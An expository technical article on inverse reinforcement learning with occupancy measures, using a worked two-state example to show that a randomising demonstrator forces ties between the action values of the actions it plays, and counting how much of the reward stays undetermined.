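# Randomising demonstrators and forced indifference in inverse reinforcement learning with occupancy measures

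## What is inferred when a reward is recovered from visit frequencies?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number for each thing the agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be the best thing to do. Arora and Doshi (2018), who surveyed the field, describe the task as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares the designer from specifying a reward by hand.

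*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two reasons to recover rewards from behaviour. A machine could learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could find out which reward an animal or other natural system is optimising. Any reward that leads to good behaviour is enough for the machine. The scientist wants to know what the animal values, so it matters which features of the recovered reward come from the behaviour and which come from the method's assumptions.

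### The decision process

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states and actions and a transition rule P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. A reward function r(s,a) gives a number for each action in each state. The process starts in a state drawn from a distribution μ0 and continues forever. A reward received h steps after the start is multiplied by γ^h, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

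A policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, and the optimal value v*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v*(s') ], where the sum runs over the next states s'.

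The quantity in square brackets is the action value Q(s,a), the discounted return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An action is optimal in a state exactly when no other action there has a higher Q.

The rest of the argument uses a small process with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the agent in its current state and moving takes it to the other, both with certainty. The discount factor is 0.5 and the process starts in state 1. The observed agent is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"). Whenever it is in state 1, it stays with probability 0.7 and moves with probability 0.3. In state 2 it always stays. It is a randomising demonstrator because it gives positive probability to two actions in the same state.

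### From behaviour to visit frequencies

The observer's record of this behaviour takes the form of an occupancy measure, which lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with early steps weighted more heavily than late ones:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^h × Pr(state s and action a at step h), where the sum runs over h = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to 1. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step (1/2 in the example), then d(s,a) is the probability that the agent's last step is to take action a in state s.

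The two-state demonstrator is still in state 1 at step h only if it has stayed h times in a row, which has probability 0.7^h. The discounted frequency of state 1 is therefore 0.5 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + …) = 0.5/0.65 = 10/13. In state 1 the agent stays and moves in the ratio 7 to 3, so d(1, stay) = 7/13 and d(1, move) = 3/13. State 2 has the remaining frequency of 3/13, and the agent always stays there, so d(2, stay) = 3/13 and d(2, move) = 0.

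An observer with real data has to estimate the occupancy measure d. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count how many of N recorded trajectories contain the pair (s,a) at step h, weight the count by γ^h, add up over the steps and multiply by (1−γ)/N. Recordings of finite length H omit a share γ^H of the total weight. With γ = 0.5 this is about 0.1% after ten steps, but it shrinks much more slowly when γ is close to 1. The estimate also has sampling error, and the derivations are easiest to follow if the observer knows d exactly.

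Dividing d(s,a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy in every state the demonstrator visits, for example (7/13)/(10/13) = 0.7. The frequencies contain no information about how the demonstrator would act in states it never reaches.

Return is linear in d, so comparing policies means comparing weighted sums. The sum of r(s,a) × d(s,a) over all pairs, written r·d, equals (1−γ) times the policy's expected discounted return. Return is not linear in the action probabilities. If the demonstrator stayed in state 1 with some other probability p, the frequency of (1, stay) would be p/(2−p), which is nonlinear in p, and longer processes give more complicated functions.

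### The occupancy polytope

A list of non-negative numbers that adds up to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy only if it satisfies a balance equation for each state, because the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. The frequency with which the agent acts in s' must equal the share due to starting there, (1−γ)μ0(s'), plus γ times the frequency with which it takes actions that lead to s'.

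In matrix form the equations read Md = (1−γ)μ0. The matrix M has a row for each state s' and a column for each pair (s,a). Its entry is 1 if s' = s and 0 otherwise, minus γP(s'|s,a). Multiplying row s' by d thus gives departures from s' minus discounted arrivals. In the example there are two such equations:

0.5 d(1, stay) + d(1, move) − 0.5 d(2, move) = 0.5

0.5 d(2, stay) + d(2, move) − 0.5 d(1, move) = 0

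The demonstrator's frequencies satisfy both, since 3.5/13 + 3/13 = 0.5 and 1.5/13 − 1.5/13 = 0.

The occupancy polytope is the set of all d with d ≥ 0 and Md = (1−γ)μ0. A polytope generalises a polygon to any number of dimensions, and the corners of this one are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The example has four frequencies and two equations, so its polytope is two-dimensional. Two of the four deterministic policies stay in state 1 forever and differ only in what they would do in a state they never reach. These two share one occupancy measure, so the polytope has three corners and is a triangle.

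| Policy | d(1, stay) | d(1, move) | d(2, stay) | d(2, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to state 2, then stay there | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The demonstrator | 7/13 | 3/13 | 3/13 | 0 |

The demonstrator's row is 7/13 of the top row plus 6/13 of the row below it. Its point lies on the edge between the corners for those two rows, and no deterministic policy produces it.

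### The forward problem and its dual

With a known reward, finding the best behaviour is now a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function over a region with flat sides:

maximise r·d subject to Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, so a deterministic optimal policy always exists. The function may also reach that maximum at other points.

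Every linear program has a partner, its dual. This one has a variable v(s) for each state:

minimise (1−γ)μ0·v subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state s and action a.

Each constraint requires the number v(s) to be at least as large as what any action in s would yield, counting the next state at its own v. In matrix form the constraints are Mᵀv ≥ r, and the optimal value function v* solves the program. The two programs fit together through one line of algebra. For any d in the polytope and any v that meets the constraints,

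r·d ≤ (Mᵀv)·d = v·(Md) = (1−γ)μ0·v.

So every permitted v gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The lowest of these bounds equals the highest return, by linear programming duality. Kim, Zhang and colleagues call the program in v the primal and the program in d the dual, but the names don't affect the mathematics.

Suppose the reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. Staying in state 2 for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so v*(2) = 2, and v*(1) = 1 because the agent must first take one unrewarded step to get there. The policy that moves at once and then stays achieves the highest possible return, r·d = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The demonstrator's return is only 3/13 (about 0.23), which is 7/26 (about 0.27) lower.

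### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

The shortfall just computed is the suboptimality gap, and the strict inverse problem is to find rewards that make it zero. A reward is exactly consistent with the demonstrator if no point of the polytope gives a higher r·d than the demonstrator's occupancy measure d_E. The feasible reward set is the set of all such rewards, and it does not include the reward in the last paragraph.

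The dual turns this definition into something an observer can check without comparing policies one by one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, state the test for a single optimal demonstrator as follows: r is feasible if and only if some v exists with

Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d_E.

In words, v must give an upper bound on the return of every policy, and the demonstrator must attain that bound. Both conditions are jointly linear in r and v, so the set of feasible rewards is a polyhedron. To write the conditions down, the observer needs the transition rule, the discount factor and the starting distribution. The conditions depend on the demonstrator only through d_E.

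The procedure yields a set of rewards that is never empty. If r belongs to the set, so does any positive multiple of r, because rescaling a reward does not change which policy is best. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Kim, Zhang and colleagues let each reward range between −1 and 1, which allows the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the demonstrator's behaviour is trivially consistent with it. Requiring rewards to sum to 1 excludes the zero reward but still allows the uniform one, which in the example assigns 1/4 to every action in every state and gives every policy r·d = 1/4.

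Ng and Russell had already identified this degeneracy as a key issue. They chose, among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, one that separates it as sharply as possible from other policies, and showed that this choice could be written as a linear program. They also penalised the size of the reward, which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules reflect the analyst's preferences, because the demonstrator's behaviour does not support one member of the feasible set over another.

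### One action per state

Ng and Russell worked with a demonstrator that does not randomise. They assumed observed behaviour to be optimal and took the policy to be a single action in each state, which they could label a1 everywhere by renaming the actions. With a reward R(s) that depends on the state alone, the value of following a1 for ever is V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a1 and I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if a1 leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action a leads to:

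(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If all these inequalities are strict, a1 is the only optimal choice in every state. Ng and Russell left open what an observer should do when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with optimality, and whether rewards might then fit the behaviour in some regions of the state space.

Later work has kept the restriction to one action per state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives the same condition in the same way. Dong's (2026) *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of optimisation models, explicitly assumes a deterministic demonstrated policy. There, the demonstrated action must beat every alternative by a margin of 1, and a penalised slack variable absorbs any shortfall. This formulation does not accommodate the two-state demonstrator.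 If an analyst entered both of its actions in state 1 as demonstrated, staying would have to beat moving by 1 and vice versa, so the slacks would add up to at least 2 whatever the reward.

The formulation in occupancy measures allows the demonstrator to randomise. Both groups led by Kim define a policy as a probability distribution over actions, and any point of the polytope, not only a corner, can serve as d_E. An observer can put 7/13, 3/13, 3/13 and 0 into the conditions above and obtain a feasible reward set, just as for a deterministic demonstrator. Other methods use a probability model that treats randomness as noise in the demonstrator's choices. Exact consistency allows for no noise, so under it every action the demonstrator plays, however rarely, must be part of an optimal policy.

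The observer of the two-state demonstrator knows the transitions, the discount factor and all four frequencies, and assumes that the behaviour is exactly optimal. In state 1, the demonstrator stays with probability 0.7 and moves with probability 0.3. What can the observer conclude about the reward from these probabilities?

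## Why must every exactly consistent reward make the demonstrated actions tie?

The observer can conclude that staying and moving are worth exactly the same to the demonstrator in state 1, counting the later rewards that each action leads to. If one action were worth more, the demonstrator would lose return every time it took the other. The values 0.7 and 0.3 don't affect this conclusion, and a demonstrator that stayed 99% of the time would leave the observer with the same set of possible rewards. Both results depend on where the demonstrator's occupancy measure lies in the occupancy polytope.

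### Where the demonstrator lies in the polytope

A deterministic policy's occupancy measure cannot lie between two others in the polytope. If it were an average of two occupancy measures, any state-action pair with frequency zero in the average would have frequency zero in both, because frequencies are never negative. Both policies would then take the deterministic policy's action in every state they visit, so all three occupancy measures would be the same. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. For the converse, it uses the fact that every corner is the only maximum of some linear function. Treated as a reward, this function has a deterministic optimal policy, as every reward does, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure. Different deterministic policies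 can share a corner in processes with a fixed number of steps too, as *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows.

The two-state demonstrator lies on an edge. The minimal face of an occupancy measure d is the smallest face that contains d. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, characterise this face for processes that eventually stop, which include discounted processes if 1−γ is treated as the probability of stopping after each step. An occupancy measure ν belongs to the minimal face of d exactly when some constant c satisfies ν(s,a) ≤ c × d(s,a) for every state s and action a. With finitely many states and actions, such a constant exists whenever ν is zero wherever d is zero. The minimal face of d is therefore the set of occupancy measures whose support, the state-action pairs with positive frequency,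 lies inside the support of d.

The proof takes a small step from d away from ν, to the point d + ε(d − ν). If that point is still in the polytope, d lies strictly between it and ν, so every face that contains d also contains ν. The balance equations hold everywhere on this line because both d and ν satisfy them, so the new point is outside the polytope only if one of its frequencies is negative.

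In the example, let ν be the policy that moves at every step, which takes the pair (2, move) with frequency 1/3. The demonstrator never moves in state 2, so even the smallest step away from ν gives that pair a frequency of −ε/3. This corner is not on the minimal face. Now let ν be the policy that stays in state 1 for ever. A step away from it produces the frequencies

7/13 − 6ε/13, 3(1+ε)/13, 3(1+ε)/13 and 0,

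which remain non-negative until ε reaches 7/6. At that value the line arrives at the corner for moving to state 2 and staying there. The minimal face is the edge between these two corners.

An observer can always explain a demonstrator by assigning reward 0 to the state-action pairs in its support and −1 to all others, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note in *Offline Inverse RL*. Under this reward, a policy's normalised return r·d is minus the total frequency it gives to pairs outside that support. The highest possible return is 0, and only the occupancy measures on the minimal face achieve it.

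The dimension of a face is the dimension of its affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains it, as *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) sets out. A corner has dimension 0 and an edge has dimension 1. For the minimal face, one can find the dimension by counting. Keep only the states the demonstrator visits and the actions it plays there. These form a decision process of their own, because a played action never leads from a visited state to an unvisited one. If the demonstrator plays k(s) actions in state s, the smaller process has as many frequencies as the k(s) add up to, and all of them are positive at d. It has one balance equation for each visited state. The equations are independent, because choosing one action per state selects a square block of the matrix M that is invertible whenever γ is below 1. Each equation removes one dimension, which leaves

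dimension of the minimal face = Σ (k(s) − 1), where the sum runs over the visited states.

The two-state demonstrator plays two actions in state 1 and one in state 2, so its minimal face has dimension 1 + 0 = 1. If a demonstrator reaches every state and plays every action in each, its minimal face is the whole polytope, and the formula gives dimension |S|(|A|−1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same dimension for the flat space that contains the polytope.

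### Splitting a randomised policy into deterministic ones

The demonstrator's point is an average of the two ends of its edge, with weights 7/13 and 6/13. These weights correspond to a different way of randomising, described by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start according to the weights and follows it from then on. An agent that drew "stay in state 1 for ever" with probability 7/13 and "move to state 2, then stay there" with probability 6/13 would produce exactly the demonstrator's frequencies.

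The weight on staying is 7/13 (about 0.54), not 0.7, because the two policies spend different amounts of time in state 1. The policy that stays forever gives state 1 a frequency of 1, while the policy that moves at once gives it a frequency of 1/2. If w is the weight on staying, the stay and move actions in state 1 have frequencies w and (1−w)/2. Setting their ratio to 7 to 3 gives w = 7/13. A weight of 0.7 would give frequencies of 0.7 and 0.15, so the observer would see the agent stay 82% of the time it is in state 1.

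For any discount factor γ, a demonstrator that stays with probability p corresponds to putting weight p(1−γ)/(1−γp) on staying for ever. If the demonstrator randomises, this weight equals p only when γ is 0, so that only the first step counts. With p = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, the weight is only about 2%, because a demonstrator that leaves state 1 with probability 0.3 at each step is in state 2 for almost all of a long future.

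Recordings of the two agents would differ, because the demonstrator sometimes stays twice and then moves, whereas the agent that draws once either leaves at the first step or never leaves. An occupancy measure omits this difference, so an observer who has only the frequencies cannot tell when the agent randomised.

In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum split a randomised policy by writing its occupancy measure as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of simpler policies. They work with undiscounted total rewards, where such an average need not exist, and *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for splitting a policy at a single state. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, every policy can be split, because the occupancy measures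 form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies, and every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. A point on a face of dimension p is an average of at most p+1 corners, as Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove in a more general setting. If a demonstrator randomises between two actions in each of ten visited states, the smallest face containing its occupancy measure has dimension 10, so eleven deterministic policies are enough to reproduce its frequencies, although there are 1,024 ways to choose one played action in each of the ten states.

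### Deriving the tie

The geometry gives a short proof. Take any exactly consistent reward r, and write the demonstrator's occupancy measure as d_E = w d₁ + (1−w) d₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Return is linear, so

r·d_E = w (r·d₁) + (1−w) (r·d₂).

Neither r·d₁ nor r·d₂ can exceed r·d_E, because d_E is optimal. Since r·d_E is an average of the two, both must equal it. The same argument works with any point of the minimal face in place of d₁, so an exactly consistent reward gives every policy on the minimal face the same return.

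In the example, staying in state 1 for ever has the normalised return r(1, stay), and moving once and then staying has ½ r(1, move) + ½ r(2, stay). The tie is the equation

r(1, stay) = ½ (r(1, move) + r(2, stay)).

The reward must also make the third corner no better than these two, which adds the inequality

⅔ r(1, move) + ⅓ r(2, move) ≤ r(1, stay).

Together the equation and the inequality describe all the exactly consistent rewards in the example.

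For any action a that the demonstrator plays in a visited state s, there is a policy that always plays a in s and copies the demonstrator everywhere else. This policy uses only demonstrated pairs, so it lies on the minimal face and is optimal. It also reaches s, since what an agent does in s has no effect on whether it gets there for the first time. An optimal policy that reaches s cannot take an inferior action there, so a must have the highest action value in s. The same holds for every other action the demonstrator plays in s, so their action values are equal.

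Linear programming gives the tie without mentioning faces. A reward is exactly consistent if some v satisfies Mᵀv ≥ r and gives an upper bound on return that the demonstrator attains. The distance between the bound and the demonstrator's return is

(1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E = Σ d_E(s,a) × [ v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') ],

where the outer sum runs over all pairs (s,a). The square bracket is the slack of the pair, the amount by which its constraint holds with room to spare. Every slack is at least zero, and so is every frequency. The sum can be zero only if each product is zero, so the slack is zero for every pair with positive frequency. This is complementary slackness. It makes v(s) equal to r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every action the demonstrator plays in s. In visited states v is then the optimal value function, and the played actions all have the action value v(s).

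If the reward is 0.5 for staying in state 1, 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for moving from either state, the optimal values are v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 2.

| Pair | Immediate reward | Discounted value of next state | Action value Q | Slack | Demonstrator's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 7/13 |
| (1, move) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/13 |
| (2, stay) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3/13 |
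| (2, move) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The demonstrator never takes the only pair with positive slack, so the suboptimality gap is zero. If staying in state 1 gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, the optimal values would not change, but the pair (1, stay) would have a slack of 0.5. Multiplying this slack by the pair's frequency, 7/13, gives a suboptimality gap of 7/26, the same as in the earlier comparison of returns.

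Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, use the same condition for systems with continuous states and actions. In inverse optimal control, as control engineers call the inverse problem, the aim is to find a cost that the demonstrator minimises. Wang and colleagues require the slack, averaged over the demonstrator's occupancy measure, to be zero. The demonstrator is optimal if and only if this holds and no slack is negative. An earlier version of one of their results required a deterministic demonstrator, and the new version also covers a randomising one.

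The Bellman equation gives the tie from within a single state. If the demonstrator is optimal, its value in a visited state s is v*(s), the highest value available there, since otherwise it could raise its return by behaving better after reaching s. Its value is also the average of Q(s,a) over the actions it plays, weighted by their probabilities. In state 1 this means

0.7 Q(1, stay) + 0.3 Q(1, move) = max of Q(1, stay) and Q(1, move).

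An average with positive weights is below the maximum of its terms unless all the terms are equal. The argument holds only if the demonstrator reaches s, because a loss in a state it never reaches does not reduce its return.

If a demonstrator plays only one action in each state it visits, its occupancy measure is a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures, so an exactly consistent reward doesn't have to make any actions tie. For a demonstrator that always plays action a1, *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) recovers the earlier linear programs from conditions on occupancy measures.

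### Long-run value and immediate reward

The forced tie is between action values. Under the reward in the table, staying in state 1 gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and moving gives none, yet both have an action value of 1. Moving leads to a state where the agent receives 1 per step instead of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the extra 0.5 at every later step is worth 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5, which equals the immediate reward given up by moving.

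The immediate rewards could also be the other way round. The equation holds if moving from state 1 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 1 gives 0.5 and staying in state 2 gives 0. To satisfy the inequality as well, moving from state 2 must give −0.5 or less. Otherwise the agent could do better by returning to state 1 and collecting the reward of 1 again. In both cases, an observer would be wrong to infer from the tie that the two actions give the demonstrator equal immediate rewards.

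The immediate rewards tie as well only in special cases, such as when the discount factor is 0 or when both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, like two buttons that always return the agent to the same screen. The second term of the action value is then identical for both actions, so equal action values imply equal immediate rewards. The two-state process is not one of these cases, so the observer must know its transition rule to work out what the tie implies about r.

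### The probabilities drop out

If the demonstrator stayed in state 1 with probability 0.5, its weight on staying for ever would be 1/3. With probability 0.99 the weight would be about 0.98, and with probability 0.01 about 0.005. All three demonstrators lie on the same edge, strictly between its ends. The derivation required only that the weights be positive, so the original demonstrator's equation and inequality describe the feasible reward set for all three.

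Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on how far apart the feasible sets of two inverse problems can be, for processes with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. The bound depends on how much the transition probabilities differ and on which actions only one of the two demonstrators plays. Such an action counts in full however rarely that demonstrator takes it, while differences in how often the two demonstrators play the same actions add nothing.

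The weighting of time steps does not matter either. Complementary slackness requires the slack to be zero wherever the frequency is positive, so any other positive weights on the same state-action pairs give the same condition. Wang and colleagues have recordings of limited length, so they cannot observe the demonstrator's frequencies over an infinite horizon. They prove that the frequencies from the recorded steps can replace the full occupancy measure in complementary slackness, provided the recordings are long enough to miss no state with non-negligible probability over the full horizon.

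The probabilities do affect the size of the gap when a reward is not exactly consistent. If the demonstrator stays with probability p and the reward for staying in state 1 is 0 instead of the 0.5 in the table, the gap is 0.5 × p/(2−p), which is about 0.49 for p = 0.99 and about 0.0025 for p = 0.01. The reward fails exact consistency in both cases, because exact consistency depends only on whether the gap is zero.

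### Policies that tie without a demonstration

When actions tie in several states at once, combinations of those actions also tie, including ones the observer has never seen together. Suppose the two-state process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. One agent always stays and another always moves, and the observer pools equal amounts of data from both, so each of the four state-action pairs has a frequency of 1/4. If the observer treats this record as the behaviour of one optimal demonstrator, the record's minimal face is the whole polytope, so every policy must tie. This includes the policy that stays in state 1 and moves in state 2, which neither agent follows.

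Direct calculation confirms it. Let x be the normalised return that both agents achieve. The agent that always stays spends half its time in each state, so r(1, stay) + r(2, stay) = 2x. The agent that always moves gives r(1, move) + r(2, move) = 2x in the same way. The two unseen policies have the returns

¾ r(1, stay) + ¼ r(2, move) for staying in state 1 and moving in state 2, and

¾ r(2, stay) + ¼ r(1, move) for moving in state 1 and staying in state 2.

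These returns add up to ¾ × 2x + ¼ × 2x = 2x. Neither can be larger than x, the best possible return, so both are exactly x. No reward of the form r(s,a) can make always staying and always moving optimal without also making the two combinations optimal. An analyst who believes that each agent has a consistent habit, and that switching between habits is a mistake, cannot express this belief in such a reward.

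The same argument applies to the demonstrator with two actions in each of ten states. An exactly consistent reward makes all 1,024 ways of choosing one action per state optimal, even though eleven or fewer of them are enough to reproduce the demonstrator's frequencies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* proves that the set of all optimal policies is the convex hull of the optimal deterministic policies. In terms of occupancy measures, this hull consists of all weighted averages of the optimal deterministic policies' occupancy measures.

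No reward therefore makes a policy uniquely optimal if the policy randomises in a state it visits. Whenever the two-state demonstrator is optimal, so is the policy that always stays in state 1. A learning algorithm trained on the recovered reward may learn that policy and never enter state 2, where the demonstrator spends 3/13 of its discounted time. It may also learn to move at once, or to stay with any other probability. Every exactly consistent reward leaves the choice among the played actions open and does not favour the demonstrator's own proportions. A deterministic demonstrator avoids this problem, because the observer can choose a reward under which the demonstrated actions are strictly better than all others in the visited states.

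Restrictions on the form of the reward can extend the tie to actions the demonstrator never takes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state-action pair. Optimal action values are then linear in the features too. If the demonstrator plays two actions in a state, and the features of a third, unplayed action lie exactly halfway between theirs, the third action's value is the average of two equal maximal values, so it is also optimal. The paper also shows that if at no step a hyperplane separates the features of the played actions from those of the unplayed ones, the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

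### Rewards inside the feasible set and on its boundary

Every exactly consistent reward makes all occupancy measures in the minimal face optimal, but some, such as the uniform reward, make others optimal too. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show in a lemma that the rewards without these additional ties are those in the relative interior of the feasible set, meaning that one can move a short distance from them in any direction along the set without leaving it. For these rewards, the optimal occupancy measures are exactly the minimal face.

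The proof compares such a reward r with a reward q that makes only the minimal face optimal, for example the one with 0 for demonstrated pairs and −1 for all others. Suppose r also made some point y outside the minimal face optimal, so that y and the demonstrator have the same return under r. Consider the reward r + ε(r − q) for a small ε > 0. The demonstrator has a strictly higher return than y under q, so subtracting a little of q gives y the higher return, and the new reward is not feasible. But r lies in the relative interior of the feasible set, so the new reward must be feasible when ε is small enough. This contradiction shows that no such y exists.

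In the two-state process, fix the rewards for the first three pairs at 0.5, 0 and 1, and let x be the reward for moving in state 2. The inequality for the third corner becomes x/3 ≤ 0.5, so the reward is feasible for any x up to 1.5. For every x below 1.5, the slack of (2, move) is positive, and the optimal policies are exactly those on the edge. At x = 1.5, the action value of moving in state 2 is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as for staying there. All three corners then have a normalised return of 0.5, and every policy is optimal.

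If rewards can have any size and sign, the feasible set is a cone, and every reward on its relative boundary adds at least one more corner to the optimal policies. The normalisation that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use creates some additional boundary because it rules out negative rewards. It turns the reward in the table into 1/3, 0, 2/3, 0, which lies on the boundary because two entries are zero, yet adds no tie. Adding 1 to each original entry before rescaling moves the reward into the relative interior without changing the ranking of policies, because the frequencies of every policy add up to 1. So rewards in the relative interior always avoid additional ties, but under this normalisation some boundary rewards do too.

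An observer who wants a reward with only the forced ties has to choose it deliberately, because a linear programming solver may return a boundary reward or the uniform one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose a penalty that favours positive slack on every pair with zero frequency. Metelli and colleagues examine a stricter rule, in which each action must either tie with the best one or fall short of it by at least a fixed margin β. This rule allows a randomising demonstrator, unlike a rule that requires one action to beat all the others, but it makes the feasible set less stable. Metelli and colleagues give examples in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities shifts the restricted set by an amount that does not shrink with the change. Without the margin, and with rewards between −1 and 1, small changes in these probabilities cause only small changes in the set.

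### States the demonstrator never reaches

The three derivations force ties only in states that the demonstrator visits. Metelli and colleagues, like some others who study feasible rewards, use a stronger definition. They call a reward feasible only if the demonstrator's policy is optimal from every state, at every step. Their observer can ask for the demonstrator's action in any state, including states the demonstrator would never reach on its own. Under that definition, randomising in a state forces a tie there, whether or not the demonstrator visits it.

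The definitions can give different results for a demonstrator that starts in state 1, always stays there, and would choose between staying and moving with equal probability if placed in state 2. Suppose staying in state 1 has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. The demonstrator gets the highest possible return, so the reward is exactly consistent with its occupancy measure. In state 2, though, moving back has an action value of 1 and staying has 0.5, so randomising there is not optimal and the stronger definition excludes the reward.

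Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli compare the two definitions in *Offline Inverse RL* for a deterministic demonstrator. They argue that an observer with a fixed set of recordings cannot in general learn the feasible set based on optimality everywhere, because that would require data from every state. Learning that set is also unnecessary if the aim is to train an agent that earns the highest return from the usual starting states. The feasible set based on return contains it, and the two are equal if the demonstrator reaches every state. Both definitions therefore give the same result for the original two-state demonstrator, which visits both states.

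The reward is also restricted in unvisited states, although no actions have to tie there. An action the demonstrator never plays may lead to such a state, and the reward must make that action no better than the demonstrated one, even if the agent acts optimally after arriving. For the demonstrator that always stays in state 1, suppose staying there has reward 1 and moving out has reward 0. Then staying in state 2 can have reward at most 2, and moving back from it at most 3. The demonstrator's behaviour sets no lower limits on these rewards and does not determine which action in state 2 is better.

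## How much of the reward do the ties leave undetermined?

The tie in the two-state process is a single equation on a reward with four entries, so an observer can still choose most of the reward freely. The slacks show exactly what is free. Write ξ(s,a) for the slack of a state-action pair, the amount by which v(s) exceeds the value of taking action a in state s. Solving its definition for the reward gives

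r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − ξ(s,a), where the sum runs over the next states s'.

Here v can be any function of the state, ξ is never negative, and ξ is zero for every pair that the demonstrator takes with positive frequency. Complementary slackness puts every exactly consistent reward into this form, and any v and ξ that meet the conditions produce an exactly consistent reward. For the two-state demonstrator the formula reads:

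r(1, stay) = 0.5 v(1)

r(1, move) = v(1) − 0.5 v(2)

r(2, stay) = 0.5 v(2)

r(2, move) = v(2) − 0.5 v(1) − ξ(2, move)

The observer may pick any numbers for v(1) and v(2) and any non-negative number for ξ(2, move). Choosing 1, 2 and 1.5, respectively, gives the reward that illustrated the tie.

Metelli and colleagues use a version for a fixed number of steps, which Lindner and others (2022) derived from a 2021 formula by Metelli and others. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the discounted version and explain its two parts. The term −ξ is the advantage of an action, which is negative when the action is worse than the demonstrator's own. The terms in v are potential shaping, which never changes the ranking of policies. Along any trajectory, the −γv(s') from one step cancels the +v(s') from the next after discounting, so only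 v of the starting state remains.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same two parts from the geometry of the polytope. Their theorem also covers demonstrators that face safety limits or earn a bonus for randomness, and the limits and the bonus each add a term.

### Counting the free dimensions

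Suppose the process can start in any state, so that the demonstrator visits all of them. The function v then contributes |S| free numbers, and ξ contributes one for each pair the demonstrator never takes. Two different choices of v and ξ never give the same reward. The rewards of one played action per state already determine v, and the remaining rewards then determine ξ. If the demonstrator plays k(s) actions in state s, the count is therefore

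dimension of the feasible set = |S||A| − Σ (k(s) − 1), where the sum runs over the states.

Each additional action the demonstrator plays in a state removes one dimension from the feasible set and adds one to the dimension of the demonstrator's minimal face. In a process with ten states and four actions, a deterministic demonstrator leaves a feasible set of all 40 dimensions. One that plays two actions in every state leaves 30, and one that plays all four leaves 10. The count also applies to the two-state demonstrator, which starts only in state 1 but visits both states. It gives 4 − 1 = 3, matching the three free numbers v(1), v(2) and ξ(2, move).

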